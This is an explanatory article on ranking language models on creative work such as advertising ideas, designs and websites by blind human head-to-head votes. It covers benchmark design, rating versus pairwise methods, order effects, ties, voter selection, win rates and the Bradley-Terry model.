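# Ranking language models on creative tasks by human head-to-head votes

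## Why creative work is compared in pairs

Ranking by head-to-head votes orders language models by how much people like their work. People see two pieces that different models made for the same request, without knowing which model made which, and pick the one they prefer. Researchers combine many of these choices into a ranking. The method suits advertising ideas, stories and designs because they have no correct answer to be checked against.

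In one comparison from advertising, the brief given to the models asks for a campaign idea for IKEA in under fifty words, based on a "strategic or cultural truth" and usable in any medium. Suppose one model proposes a campaign about the furniture people keep after a break-up, and another proposes that IKEA refurnish hospital waiting rooms. An art director reads both ideas, labelled only X and Y, and picks one, which counts as one vote. The two ideas are illustrations, but the brief and ballot come from *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), where the voters were advertising professionals. They could also answer that the two ideas were too similar or that they were not sure.

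Each judgement between two outputs is a pairwise comparison. It ends in a win for one model or, if the ballot allows it, a tie. A model's head-to-head win rate against another model is the share of their decided comparisons that it wins. If voters decide 100 comparisons between models A and B and pick A in 55, A's head-to-head win rate against B is 55%. A model's average win rate is the share of decided comparisons it wins across all opponents. Neither figure includes ties. A ranking lists models from most to least preferred, either by win rate or by a score that a statistical formula derives from the votes. An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores outputs in a person's place.

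Anyone using such a ranking needs to know what the votes measure, since voters may reward length or polish as well as good ideas. Users also need to know how certain the order is and whether a cheaper method, such as an AI judge or an automatic metric, could replace the voters.

### A task without an answer key

Responses to the IKEA brief can't be marked against an answer key, as sums can, because there are countless good ideas and two of them may not share a single word. Bhat and colleagues point out that this limits the value of automatic scores that count the overlap between an output and a reference text.

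Creativity researchers usually define a creative product as one that is both novel and appropriate. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called this the standard definition in 2012, and Bhat and colleagues adopt it for advertising. A plan for IKEA to open a casino on the Moon would be novel but of no use to the company. A picture of a happy family on a sofa would fit the brand but be too familiar to count as novel. Both criteria call for judgement, because how new an idea seems depends on what the judge has seen before, and how well it fits depends on what the judge knows about the brand.

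The professionals who voted never received this definition. They judged creativity directly, without a list of criteria, so a vote doesn't show whether the winner was fresher or just closer to the brief.

*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) ranks AI tools that build websites from written descriptions. It defines design quality as the probability that a professional designer prefers one layout to another when asked which they would sooner deliver to a client. Under that definition, the votes are what quality means rather than evidence of it. This is a tidy solution, but it depends heavily on who votes and how the question is worded.

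### What a score from 1 to 5 involves

The common alternative is to have people score each output on its own. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) describes rating on a short scale, usually from 1 to 5, as the most frequent way people evaluate machine-written text.

A judge who scores ideas has to read only one at a time, but giving an idea a 3 requires some picture of what a 2 and a 4 look like, and the judge has to keep that picture steady from one idea to the next. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, prefer pairs for this reason, since choosing between two conversations doesn't require a consistent standard across the whole set. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, give an example from a task in which people score words by how positive they are. Nobody can sensibly score "good"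 lower than "okay" or higher than "great", so each score involves comparisons with words that are not on the screen.

When judges score creative work on a scale, two with the same opinion can give different scores, and one judge can give different scores on different days. Some judges use only part of the scale. A five-point scale may be too coarse to separate two items that a judge can easily tell apart, while a finer one can overwhelm judges and make them less consistent. Asking judges to choose between two items avoids most of these problems, since a strict judge and a lenient one can both prefer the same item. However, the vote does not show how much better that item is, or whether either is any good.

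### Which method gives more consistent judgements

The closest test comes from painting. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, judge 150 works. The experts first scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day rest, they compared the same paintings in pairs on the same five points, with ties allowed. Experts differed in how they used the scale. The strictest expert's average score was 2.30 and the most lenient's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%.

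The experts agreed more when they compared paintings in pairs than when they scored them. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among several rankings that reaches 1 when all are identical, was 0.795 for the pairs and 0.697 for the scores. Zhao and colleagues also used each expert's scores to infer which painting in a pair the expert preferred. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs when their preferences were inferred this way, and on 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly. The difference was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour. This is encouraging for advertising ideas, which are also hard to break into parts and which voters judge as a whole.

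The study's design favours pairwise comparison in two ways. The experts already knew the paintings when they compared them, and they spent about 108 hours in total on comparing but only 7 on scoring. Each expert's pairwise ranking is based on far more judgements, which may explain part of the difference in Kendall's W. The extra judgements explain less of the difference in unanimous verdicts, because each verdict concerns a single pair.

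In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) had 100 participants watch short videos of a talking avatar. Participants scored how human-like its movements were from 1 to 5, and also picked the more human-like of two videos. Some scored first and others compared first, to control for the effect of order. The pooled judgements had a reliability of 0.77 for pairs and 0.62 for scores, where 1 would mean no disagreement. Participants took 25 seconds to compare a pair and 31 seconds to score two videos, but only the comparison page let them play both videos at once. Both methods ranked the videos in broadly similar orders and picked up the large difference in quality between two of the systems. The study found no strong evidence for preferring either method.

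Smaller results also support using comparisons. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants judged how well captions fitted pictures, and they agreed more often when comparing than when rating. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* cites a 2007 finding that people who scored texts took longer and agreed less than people who ranked them.

One drawback of comparing items in pairs is that the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Ten items make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Best-worst scaling reduces the work by showing the judge four items and asking for the best and the worst, which settles five of the six pairs among them. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested this method by having crowd workers judge how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were. They collected equal numbers of responses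 with best-worst choices and with a nine-point scale, then randomly split each set of responses in half and checked how well the halves agreed. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for the scale. The gap was wider with few responses per item, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% of the responses that the scale needed.

A correlation of 0.95 is already high, and the choice of method hardly mattered for plain single words. It mattered more for awkward items, such as positive phrases that contain a negation ("nothing wrong"). On those phrases, the two halves correlated at 0.79 with best-worst choices and at only 0.17 with the scale. When workers scored the same item a second time, minutes or days later, they gave a different number in 37% of cases. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure how much harder it is to compare four items than to rate one, so equal numbers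 of responses may not mean equal effort.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that choosing gives more consistent results than scoring, especially when the quality being judged is hard to define. None of them used advertising ideas. They also measure agreement, which can come from a bias the judges share.

Unlike pairwise comparisons, scores can show whether a system is good. Wolfert and colleagues warn that a poor system can beat a very poor one in nearly every comparison. Zhao and colleagues therefore used pairwise comparisons to order the paintings and set the scale with paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) also collects both comparisons and scores. Creative professionals first choose between outputs without a rubric and explain each choice, then rate the outputs on separate scales, including one for how faithfully the output follows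 the brief.

### Comparative judgement in schools

Exam researchers in England have argued for more than twenty years about the same choice, whether to mark essays individually or compare them in pairs. Examiners normally mark an essay against a mark scheme that describes each level of performance. In comparative judgement, they decide which of two essays is better, and a statistical model turns many such decisions into a score for each essay. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) reproduces the instructions for both methods. The mark scheme distinguishes a "wide" range of sentence structures from an "ambitious" one. The instructions for comparing pairs say "Gut reaction/instinct is fine" and tell examiners not to re-mark the essays.

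Advocates of comparative judgement cite its very high reliability, often above 0.9. Reliability estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between essays rather than noise. Many of the highest figures came from adaptive pairing, in which software uses the results so far to match essays of similar apparent quality. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated this procedure and got reliabilities above 0.8 from random data. This can happen when an essay with a few lucky early wins then meets mostly other early winners, so few later comparisons can bring its score back down.

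Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real English essays. Adaptive pairing gave a reported reliability of 0.97, against 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other and 0.70 in a separate study without adaptive pairing. The scores from that last study still matched the principal examiner's marks slightly better. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the dispute and the remedy later developed by the team behind the adaptive software.

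This criticism applies to AI evaluation too. In *UI-Bench*, Jung and colleagues justify using pairwise votes partly by citing reliabilities of 0.95 to 0.97 from two 2012 studies. Holmes, Black and Morin point out in *Rank ordering versus marking*, a report for the English exams regulator Ofqual, that at least one of those studies used adaptive pairing. The case for pairwise comparison does not depend on those figures.

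The act of comparing may itself add little to the benefit of pairwise judgement. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 English essays that one group of examiners had compared in pairs and another group of 17 had marked in the ordinary way. For every real comparison, they looked up the marks that one marker had given the same two essays and treated the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They then ran these artificial comparisons through the statistical model. The resulting scores predicted the pupils' other English results about as well as scores from the real comparisons did. On this evidence, the gain comes from pooling many judges and from a model that evens out differences in their strictness.

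The Ofqual study fits that reading. Examiners ranked 60 history answers for each of three exam questions, and their rankings correlated with the principal examiner's at 0.59 on average. For ordinary marks the correlation was 0.57, a difference well within chance. Pairwise comparison of the same answers gave reliabilities of 0.87 to 0.88, but these pool all the examiners' judgements, so Holmes and colleagues do not compare them with the two correlations.

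Comparing essays in pairs doesn't always save time either. Benton and Gallacher put a paired judgement at 3.5 minutes and the marking of one essay at about 7. Because each essay needs many comparisons, the full exercise took 23.5 minutes per essay, compared with 14 for marking each essay twice, which predicted results equally well. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also advise researchers to require a reliability of 0.8 rather than the usual 0.7.

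If Benton and Gallacher are right, the stability of a ranking of AI models depends mainly on how many people vote and how varied they are. Collecting a few dozen votes as pairwise comparisons would not make them especially reliable.

### From Thurstone to Arena

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people may be more consistent when they compare two things than when they judge one alone, and he worked out how to use such comparisons to place items on a scale. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that gives each competitor a single number for its strength, and most rankings of AI models now use it. Around 1960 the United States Chess Federation adopted a similar system by the physicist Arpad Elo, which treats each game as a comparison between two players and moves more points when the result is unexpected.

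Chatbot Arena brought head-to-head voting to language models in 2023. Visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. By 2024 the site had gathered more than 240,000 votes on over 50 models. It later became LMArena and is now Arena (2026), a company with separate rankings for text, web development, images, video and other kinds of work. In February 2026 it counted more than five million votes, and its published rankings cover hundreds of models. Arena reports each score with a confidence interval, a range that shows how precise the score is, and has released its ranking code for anyone to use.

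Arena's voters are members of the public who bring their own requests. Bhat and colleagues doubt that results from such voters carry over to advertising, because most creative requests on public sites resemble general creative writing and few come with a brand and a brief. Their benchmark also collects a single vote on each anonymous pair, but it uses briefs fixed in advance and recruits voters who work in advertising.

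## How the votes are collected

Before anyone votes, a benchmark's organisers write the briefs, decide which models to pair, design the ballot and recruit the voters. Each of these choices can change which model ranks higher.

### The briefs and the outputs

Bhat and colleagues picked 100 brands from 17 countries and 12 market categories, including Nike, IKEA, Salesforce and UNICEF. They used the same three briefs for every brand, changing only the name. *Insights* calls for a surprising observation, in under ten words, that could start a campaign. *Ideas* is the brief from the IKEA example. *Wild Ideas* has the same 50-word limit but calls for something that no traditional agency would dare to present. Sixteen models answered the briefs, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model used as a baseline.

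Every model also received the same standing instructions to answer in one plain sentence, with no list, emoji, introduction or explanation. Bhat and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 1.0, the default for most providers. At this setting, a model usually gives a different answer each time it gets the same brief. Each vote therefore compares two particular answers, and it takes many votes to tell whether a model is better or was just lucky.

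The strict format keeps most differences in presentation from affecting the votes. Without it, one model might write a page of headings and bullet points with a paragraph on why its idea would work, while another wrote a single line. Voters might then choose the fuller answer regardless of how good the idea was. Answers can still differ in length, since ideas of 20 and 49 words are both within the limit.

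The one-sentence format leaves out much of what agencies do. A model can't defend its idea, show how it would work as a film or a poster, or improve it after criticism. Bhat and colleagues warn that results may differ for longer formats and for work that combines text with images, and that other temperature settings or instructions could change the ranking.

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* covers more of the process. Its briefs come from professionals' own projects and follow the work through three stages: finding a direction, producing a mock-up and making final corrections. The outputs are advertising images, brand images, product videos, landing pages and desktop apps. In the later stages, models may also receive an image to work from. Results varied widely by stage. For landing pages, Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its comparisons when finding a direction but only 50% at the mock-up stage,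 where Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 69%. No model led at all three stages in any of the five kinds of work.

Organisers also decide how many attempts a model gets. In *UI-Bench*, Jung and colleagues gave each website builder up to two fresh attempts at a brief, with up to two repairs per attempt, and kept the first page that displayed properly. This kept broken pages away from the voters, but it also meant that a tool was not penalised for failing at first. One tool, Figma Make, came second out of ten even though it accepted no more than 500 characters and so received summaries of briefs that ran to 150 words or more for its rivals.

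### Which models meet

Sixteen models make 120 pairs, and with 300 briefs there are 36,000 possible match-ups. Bhat and colleagues collected 11,012 votes, so more than two thirds of these match-ups never took place. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair received about 92 votes.

The simplest scheme draws pairs at random while keeping the number of appearances equal across models. Each model then meets a similar mix of opponents, which makes average win rates comparable. If the draw were uneven, a model that often met GPT-3.5 Turbo would look better than one that rarely did. Bhat and colleagues balanced brands and briefs across voters, but their paper does not explain how they drew the two models in each pair.

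*The Human Creativity Benchmark* collects votes on every pair of models. Four models compete in each kind of work, which makes six pairs, and an evaluator judges all six for one brief before moving on to the next. Each model is therefore compared with all the others on the same brief by the same person. Judging every pair also reveals inconsistent judgements, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

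This scheme requires many more votes as models are added. With 16 models, each person would have to cast 120 votes per brief. Even with four models, each voter sees every output three times. A voter who dislikes an image the first time will probably reject it twice more, so six votes from one person contain less information than six votes from different people. Asking people to rank all four outputs might not be quicker. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared screens for ranking lists with screens for choosing between two items and found no difference in decision time per item.

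Contra, the freelance network whose staff helped to create *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, uses a different scheme for its public ranking, Creative Arena. As Contra's *Methodology* explains, a voter picks a category and the software selects a brief and four models, which then compete in a bracket of six battles:

1. Model A meets model B, and model C meets model D.
2. The two winners meet, and the two losers meet.
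3. The two models with one win each meet.
4. The two models that now have two wins each meet.

In a bracket, each vote helps determine which models meet next. If the voter picks B over A in the opening battle, B next faces the other winner and A faces the other loser. A careless vote can therefore change a model's opponents for the rest of the round.

The bracket also distorts average win rates. Suppose four models are clearly ranked by quality and the better one always wins. If every pair meets once, the second-best model wins two of its three comparisons, or 67%. In the bracket, it always loses twice to the best model and wins its other two battles, for a win rate of 50%. At least one pair never meets, whatever the votes. In Contra's published example, A meets B twice and never meets C. The example also ranks C above D, probably by mistake, since its pairings imply that D beat C and that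 C won no battles.

Unlike a plain win rate, a score that accounts for the strength of each opponent can correct much of this distortion. The advantage of a bracket is that it ranks all four models after every round and collects more votes on models that are hard to separate.

Active sampling uses all the results so far to choose the next pair. In *UI-Bench*, each expert first sees all 30 briefs once. The software gives a pair higher priority if its tools have appeared only a few times, still have uncertain scores or look evenly matched, and lower priority if the expert has already seen it.

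Even matches are useful because their results are hard to predict. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one vote gives about the gap between two models is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first model wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one model wins 90% of the time, so a vote on the even match gives nearly three times as much information. Choosing even matches would help little for advertising ideas, because Bhat and colleagues estimate that their best model would beat their worst only about 61% of the time. A vote on that pair still gives 95% as much information as a vote on an even match.

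Active sampling can also inflate reliability, as Bramley and Wheadon's simulation showed. One compromise is to pair items at random at first and choose pairs actively later. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026), participants compared places to publish research. The first round paired these at random, and later rounds favoured pairs of similar rank. The designers began favouring such pairs after feedback from testers, but they warn that using prior information to choose pairs could introduce bias.

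Organisers sometimes choose pairs of models for practical reasons. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for a programming editor that shows two code suggestions at once. It has to wait for the slower model, and programmers were less likely to vote the longer they waited. The extension therefore favours pairs of fast models, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. But slow models appear less often as a result, so their scores are based on fewer votes.

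### What the voter sees

All these benchmarks hide the models' names so that a company's reputation doesn't sway the vote. Bhat and colleagues revealed the names only after participants had submitted their choices. Jung and colleagues also removed clues to the models' identities from web addresses. Hiding other people's votes also helps. Jung and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which a single early up-vote raised a post's final score by about 25%.

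The benchmarks differ on whether voters can see the brief. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* keeps the brief and any reference images on the screen during every comparison. Bhat and colleagues show the brand and the type of brief. Creative Arena shows the category, such as a logo or an advertisement, but hides the brief, so voters can judge whether the work looks good but not whether it suits what the client wanted. A striking logo for the wrong kind of business could easily win. If creative work has to be appropriate as well as novel, Creative Arena's votes don't measure much of its appropriateness.

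*The Human Creativity Benchmark* has no rubric for the choice, but its evaluators first read guidelines that described each stage of the work and outlined the criteria for the later ratings. Those criteria may have influenced their choices, though one evaluator of desktop apps reported judging by personal taste.

The paper on the benchmark gives two accounts of when evaluators explain their choices in writing. The main text describes a reason after each choice, but an appendix describes a single answer after all six, once evaluators have seen the resulting ranking of the outputs. People who know they must justify each choice may favour qualities that are easy to put into words, such as readable text, over a mood or a sense of surprise. A question at the end can't affect choices already made on that brief, but evaluators who have just seen a neat ranking may describe their reasons as more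 consistent than they were.

### Whether people favour one side of the screen

An order effect is voters' tendency to prefer an output because of its position. If voters favoured the left and one model always appeared there, that model would get more votes than the quality of its outputs justified. Benchmarks therefore randomise the positions, so each model gets the favoured one about half the time.

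Placing outputs randomly on the left or right keeps position from favoring any one model, but some votes still depend on position rather than content. If one vote in ten goes to the left-hand output regardless of what it contains, a model that would win 60% of its comparisons if voters ignored position will win 59%. A strong position effect would therefore make all models look more alike.

The most direct test for order effects is to show a judge the same pair twice, with the positions swapped. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee et al., 2023) uses this test on AI judges and counts an order effect whenever a judge picks the same position both times. Human voters may remember their first answer, so a simpler check for them is to place the outputs at random and count how often each side wins.

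In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants compared two versions of a chatbot's answer that contained the same advertisement in different places, and the software randomly chose which version appeared on the left. Excluding ties, participants chose the left-hand version 50.8% of the time when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label and 50.9% when it did not. This rate varied between participants, with a standard deviation of five to six percentage points, but chance could explain much of that variation because the typical participant judged only about 49 pairs.

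Other studies found larger effects or are harder to interpret:

- In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators who compared chatbot answers favoured the second one by 5.1%. The cause may be that the second answer made a fresher impression, or that stronger models had written more of the second answers.
- *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second of two randomly placed answers almost exactly half the time. This is evidence against an order effect only if the voters saw the answers in that random order. Shuffling the answers after the vote would produce the same figure.
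- *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) tested whether students who had given several projects the same grade then preferred the ones they had seen first or last. The results looked no different from those of randomly shuffled projects.
- *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used a change in 2009 to how the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange ordered answers with equal scores. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page.

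The order of the options seems to affect people's votes only weakly when they compare two at a time, with a gap of about two to five percentage points between the sides. Order is more of a problem in long lists, probably because people stop reading before the end. This is a reason to show voters short ideas in pairs, which they can easily read in full.

Position can also affect how much effort a vote takes. In Copilot Arena, the two suggestions appear one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one, as in ordinary programming tools, while accepting the bottom one takes Shift+Tab. Users could choose the top suggestion out of habit alone, so Chi and colleagues randomise the order and record which model was on top.

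### Ties and skips

Voters often have no preference, especially between two short ideas for the same brand. *UI-Bench* and *The Human Creativity Benchmark* make them choose anyway. Bhat and colleagues let voters answer "too similar", which counts as a draw, or "not sure", which skips the pair.

Whether voters can declare a tie affects the win rates. Suppose 100 people compare ideas from models A and B, and 40 have no preference. Of the other 60, 36 prefer A. If the 40 can declare a tie, A wins 36 of the 60 decided comparisons, or 60%. If they have to choose and split evenly, A wins 56 of 100, or 56%. The opinions are the same, but the forced choice makes the models look closer. Win rates from ballots with and without a tie button are therefore not directly comparable.

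Forcing a choice can still be useful, because people can have a slight preference that they would not report if they could call a tie. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators both scored answers and compared them. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A tie button might have hidden some of those preferences. In the other 54.5%, annotators had no consistent preference, so a forced choice would mostly have added noise.

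The wording of the buttons also affects how people vote. "Too similar" fits two versions of the same idea, but not two very different ideas that are equally good. A voter who likes both has to pick one at random, call them similar or skip the pair, so the number of draws in the benchmark is a poor measure of how often two models were equally good. Ai and colleagues offer a plain "Tie" and keep these answers in their analysis, because the choice between two positions for an advertisement may make no difference to the reader. The next section explains how ties affect the scores under different formulas.

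Copilot Arena has no tie button, but programmers can ignore both suggestions and keep typing, which they usually did. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes. Its ranking is based on the rare cases in which a programmer accepted a suggestion, so it is weak evidence of how often a model's suggestions were useful.

### The question on the ballot

Voters can judge the same pair differently if the question changes. For *UI-Bench*, Jung and colleagues asked designers which project they would deliver to a client, not which they liked more, because they worried that the second question would measure personal taste instead of professional standards. This is plausible, since an art director may love an idea and still know that the client would never buy it. However, Jung and colleagues did not test both questions, so it is unclear how much the wording changed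 their ranking.

*LLMAdBench* shows how much votes can depend on the question asked. Ai and colleagues took 258 real conversations with a chatbot and added a suitable advertisement before each answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Participants compared all six pairs of positions, with and without a label marking the advertisement as sponsored. For every pair they answered six questions, including which version they preferred overall and which advertisement they would click if they had to click one.

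Ai and colleagues turned the answers into a score for each position. The four scores for a question add up to 1, so each would be 0.25 if people had no preference.

| Position of the advertisement | Overall preference, no label | Click likelihood, no label | Overall preference, labelled | Click likelihood, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.288 | 0.176 | 0.304 |
| Early in the answer | 0.234 | 0.188 | 0.209 | 0.174 |
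| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.199 | 0.252 | 0.153 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.325 | 0.364 | 0.369 |

Without a label, people preferred the advertisement late in the answer but thought they would be more likely to click it at the end. The scores imply that the late position would win about 56% of decided comparisons with the end position on overall preference, but only 38% on clicks. The same people judged the same pairs on both questions, so the better position for an unlabelled advertisement depends on whether a publisher wants satisfied readers or clicks. With a label, the end position led on both questions.

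People answered some questions almost identically. When there was no label, the version they found more natural was also the one they preferred overall 97% of the time, leaving ties aside. They preferred the version they rated higher for click likelihood 75% of the time, and the one with the more noticeable advertisement only 30% of the time.

These differences may understate the effect of wording, because all six questions appeared together and people may have tried to keep their answers consistent. The clicks were also hypothetical, and an AI model reworded each advertisement to fit its surroundings, so the versions did not differ in position alone. The study concerns where to put an advertisement, not which advertising idea is best, but the same lesson applies to creative benchmarks. Voters asked to choose the most creative idea may pick a different winner from voters asked which idea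 would sell more furniture.

In Copilot Arena, programmers vote by using a model's code rather than by answering a question. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The two also differ in their tasks and users, so the voting method may explain only part of the difference between the rankings.

### Who votes

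Bhat and colleagues recruited 678 volunteers through the newsletters and forums of seven trade bodies, including D&AD and the American Association of Advertising Agencies. Strategists and planners were the largest group, followed by groups such as marketers, copywriters and art directors. Most voters were from the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, and many were between 35 and 54. Men cast 6,860 votes and women 3,871. A few participants worked outside the industry, but leaving them out barely changed the ranking.

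The voters chose to take part, and people who answer a newsletter about AI and creativity may be more interested in AI than their colleagues are. The organiser, Springboards, also has an interest in the subject because it sells an AI platform to the advertising industry, and all three authors work there. Springboards' *Advertising Industry Associations Partner to Launch World’s First LLM Benchmark for Creativity* (2025) calls the project independent and led by the industry, but also says the company backs it. None of the 16 models was Springboards' own, so the company had no obvious reason to favour any of them.

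*The Human Creativity Benchmark* used 28 professionals from 13 countries. Its organisers selected them from Contra's network for their skills and gave them work in their own field to judge. The paper reports 5,940 pairwise judgements, or about 212 per person, although the released data contain only 3,174. Volunteers in the advertising benchmark cast about 16 votes each.

With about five evaluators for each kind of work, one person's taste can account for a fifth of the votes and may decide a close contest, while among 678 voters an unusual taste has little effect. However, the small group judged the same outputs many times, which makes it possible to measure how much professionals agree. In the advertising benchmark, there are so few votes for the number of possible match-ups that few pairs of ideas can have had many judges.

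Other benchmarks fall between these two. Jung and colleagues invited 194 people with professional experience in design, web development or research and asked each for 60 votes. They received 4,075 votes, an average of 21 per person. Ai and colleagues used students and researchers from universities in the United States, Canada and China. Their paper gives the number of participants as 12 in one place, but in another it lists 30 for the unlabelled advertisements and 32 for the labelled ones. The totals imply that each pair had only one judge in each condition.

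After volunteers had judged 15 pairs, Bhat and colleagues showed them a provisional ranking of the models based on their own votes. Fifteen pairs contain 30 ideas, fewer than two for each of the 16 models, so the ranking was mostly down to luck. It may have encouraged people to reach 15 votes, and the average of 16 suggests that many stopped soon afterwards. The ranking probably had little effect on later votes, because the ideas remained anonymous and a participant could favour a model only by recognising its style.

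Organisers also have to decide which votes to trust. Ai and colleagues asked participants which version showed the advertisement earlier and had them copy out its text, then replaced the answers of those who failed. Jung and colleagues required voters to open each website in full screen before choosing. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) selected 6,858 votes on websites from Arena and kept only those from people who had spent between one and ten minutes using the sites. It also removed ties and pairs of sites whose code was almost identical. Checks like these are harder to design for one-sentence ideas. A professional can read and reject one in seconds, so a short voting time does not distinguish careless voters from experienced ones.

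## From votes to win rates and a ranking

### The table of head-to-head results

Organisers first put the votes into a table with a row and a column for every model. Each cell gives the row model's win rate against the column model. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* publishes such a table for four models that made product videos, at the stage of finding a direction. The last column of that table gives each model's average win rate.

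| | Against Veo 3.1 | Against Kling 3.0 | Against Grok Imagine | Against Seedance 1.5 | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | – | 63.9% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Kling 3.0 | 36.1% | – | 52.8% | 63.9% | 50.9% |
| Grok Imagine | 41.7% | 47.2% | – | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 38.9% | 36.1% | 50.0% | – | 41.7% |

The percentages fit 36 votes per pair, so Veo's 63.9% against Kling means 23 wins and 13 losses. Kling's 36.1% against Veo comes from the same 36 votes. Every comparison produces one win and one loss, so if all pairs have the same number of votes, the average win rates of four models must add up to 200%. Readers can use this total to quickly check what a published "win rate" is.

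Bhat and colleagues publish a table of the same kind for their 16 models, leaving out draws and skipped pairs.

### What "win rate" can mean

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* uses "win rate" for two different quantities. For landing pages at the first stage, its charts give Claude Opus 4.6 a win rate of 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 58%, Qwen 3.5 38% and GPT-5.3 Codex 25%. These add up to 201%, which is 200% apart from rounding. For the same models and stage, the main results table lists pairwise win rates of 0.533, 0.367, 0.000 and 0.100, which add up to 1.

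The figures in the results table are most likely each model's share of first places. Five evaluators each judged six briefs, which makes 30 rankings of the four models, and the figures match 16, 11, 0 and 3 first places out of 30. All the other entries in the table also fit whole numbers of first places. The figures can't be average win rates, because Qwen's is zero even though it won 38% of its comparisons. They can't be shares of all wins either, because Claude's would then be 0.40, which doesn't match the table. The paper doesn't define the figures as shares of first places, so this is an inference from the numbers.

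Average win rate and share of first places can produce different winners. In the first stage for brand images, GPT Image 1.5 had the highest average win rate, at 63%, and Gemini 3 Image came third with 49%. But Gemini led on first places, with 38% to GPT Image's 33%. Given its lower win rate, Gemini must also have finished near the bottom quite often. An agency that collects images from several models and uses only the best might want to include Gemini, while one that relies on a single model would be safer with GPT Image.

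The choice of measure also affects one of the benchmark's main findings, that no model led at all three stages in any kind of work. The finding holds for average win rates, but by share of first places, Gemini 3 Image led at all three stages for brand images.

A win rate can also be calculated with a statistical formula instead of by counting how often voters picked one model over another. Bhat and colleagues, for example, calculated their best model's 61% win rate against their worst from the two models' strengths, which they had fitted to all the votes. One reason to calculate a win rate this way is that models may face different opponents.

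### When opponents differ

Suppose three models have these results:

| Pair | Votes | Result | Head-to-head win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 200 | 120–80 | A wins 60% |
| A against C | 20 | 15–5 | A wins 75% |
| B against C | 900 | 600–300 | B wins 67% |

A beats both of its rivals, and it beats C by a wider margin than B does. But B has the higher average win rate because 82% of its comparisons were against the weak model C, compared with only 9% of A's. B won 680 of its 1,100 comparisons (61.8%), while A won 135 of 220 (61.4%).

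A simple remedy is to average each model's head-to-head win rates, giving every opponent the same weight. A then ranks first with 67.5%, followed by B with 53.3% and C with 29.2%. However, this method gives A's 20 votes against C as much weight as B's 900. It also fails when some pairs have never been compared, which is common on public sites that rank hundreds of models.

### The Bradley-Terry model

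The Bradley-Terry model deals with both problems by giving each model one strength, θ, and predicting every head-to-head win rate from the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

If the strengths are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 0.45, the gap between the best and worst models in Bhat and colleagues' ranking, gives 61%.

The arithmetic is easier with weights. A model's weight is e raised to the power of its strength, and if a and b are the weights of A and B, the same formula becomes:

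P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A model with a weight of 3 therefore beats a model with a weight of 2 in three comparisons out of five. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this formula in 1929, more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, 2024).

The next step is to find the weights that make the observed votes most probable. The probability of all the votes, given a set of weights, is called the likelihood. Analysts usually work with its logarithm, which turns a product of over a thousand small numbers into a sum. For the three models, leaving out a constant, it is:

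ln L = 120 ln(a/(a+b)) + 80 ln(b/(a+b)) + 15 ln(a/(a+c)) + 5 ln(c/(a+c)) + 600 ln(b/(b+c)) + 300 ln(c/(b+c))

Equal weights give a value of −776.3. The highest possible value is −718.7, and it occurs when the weights are in the ratio 3:2:1.

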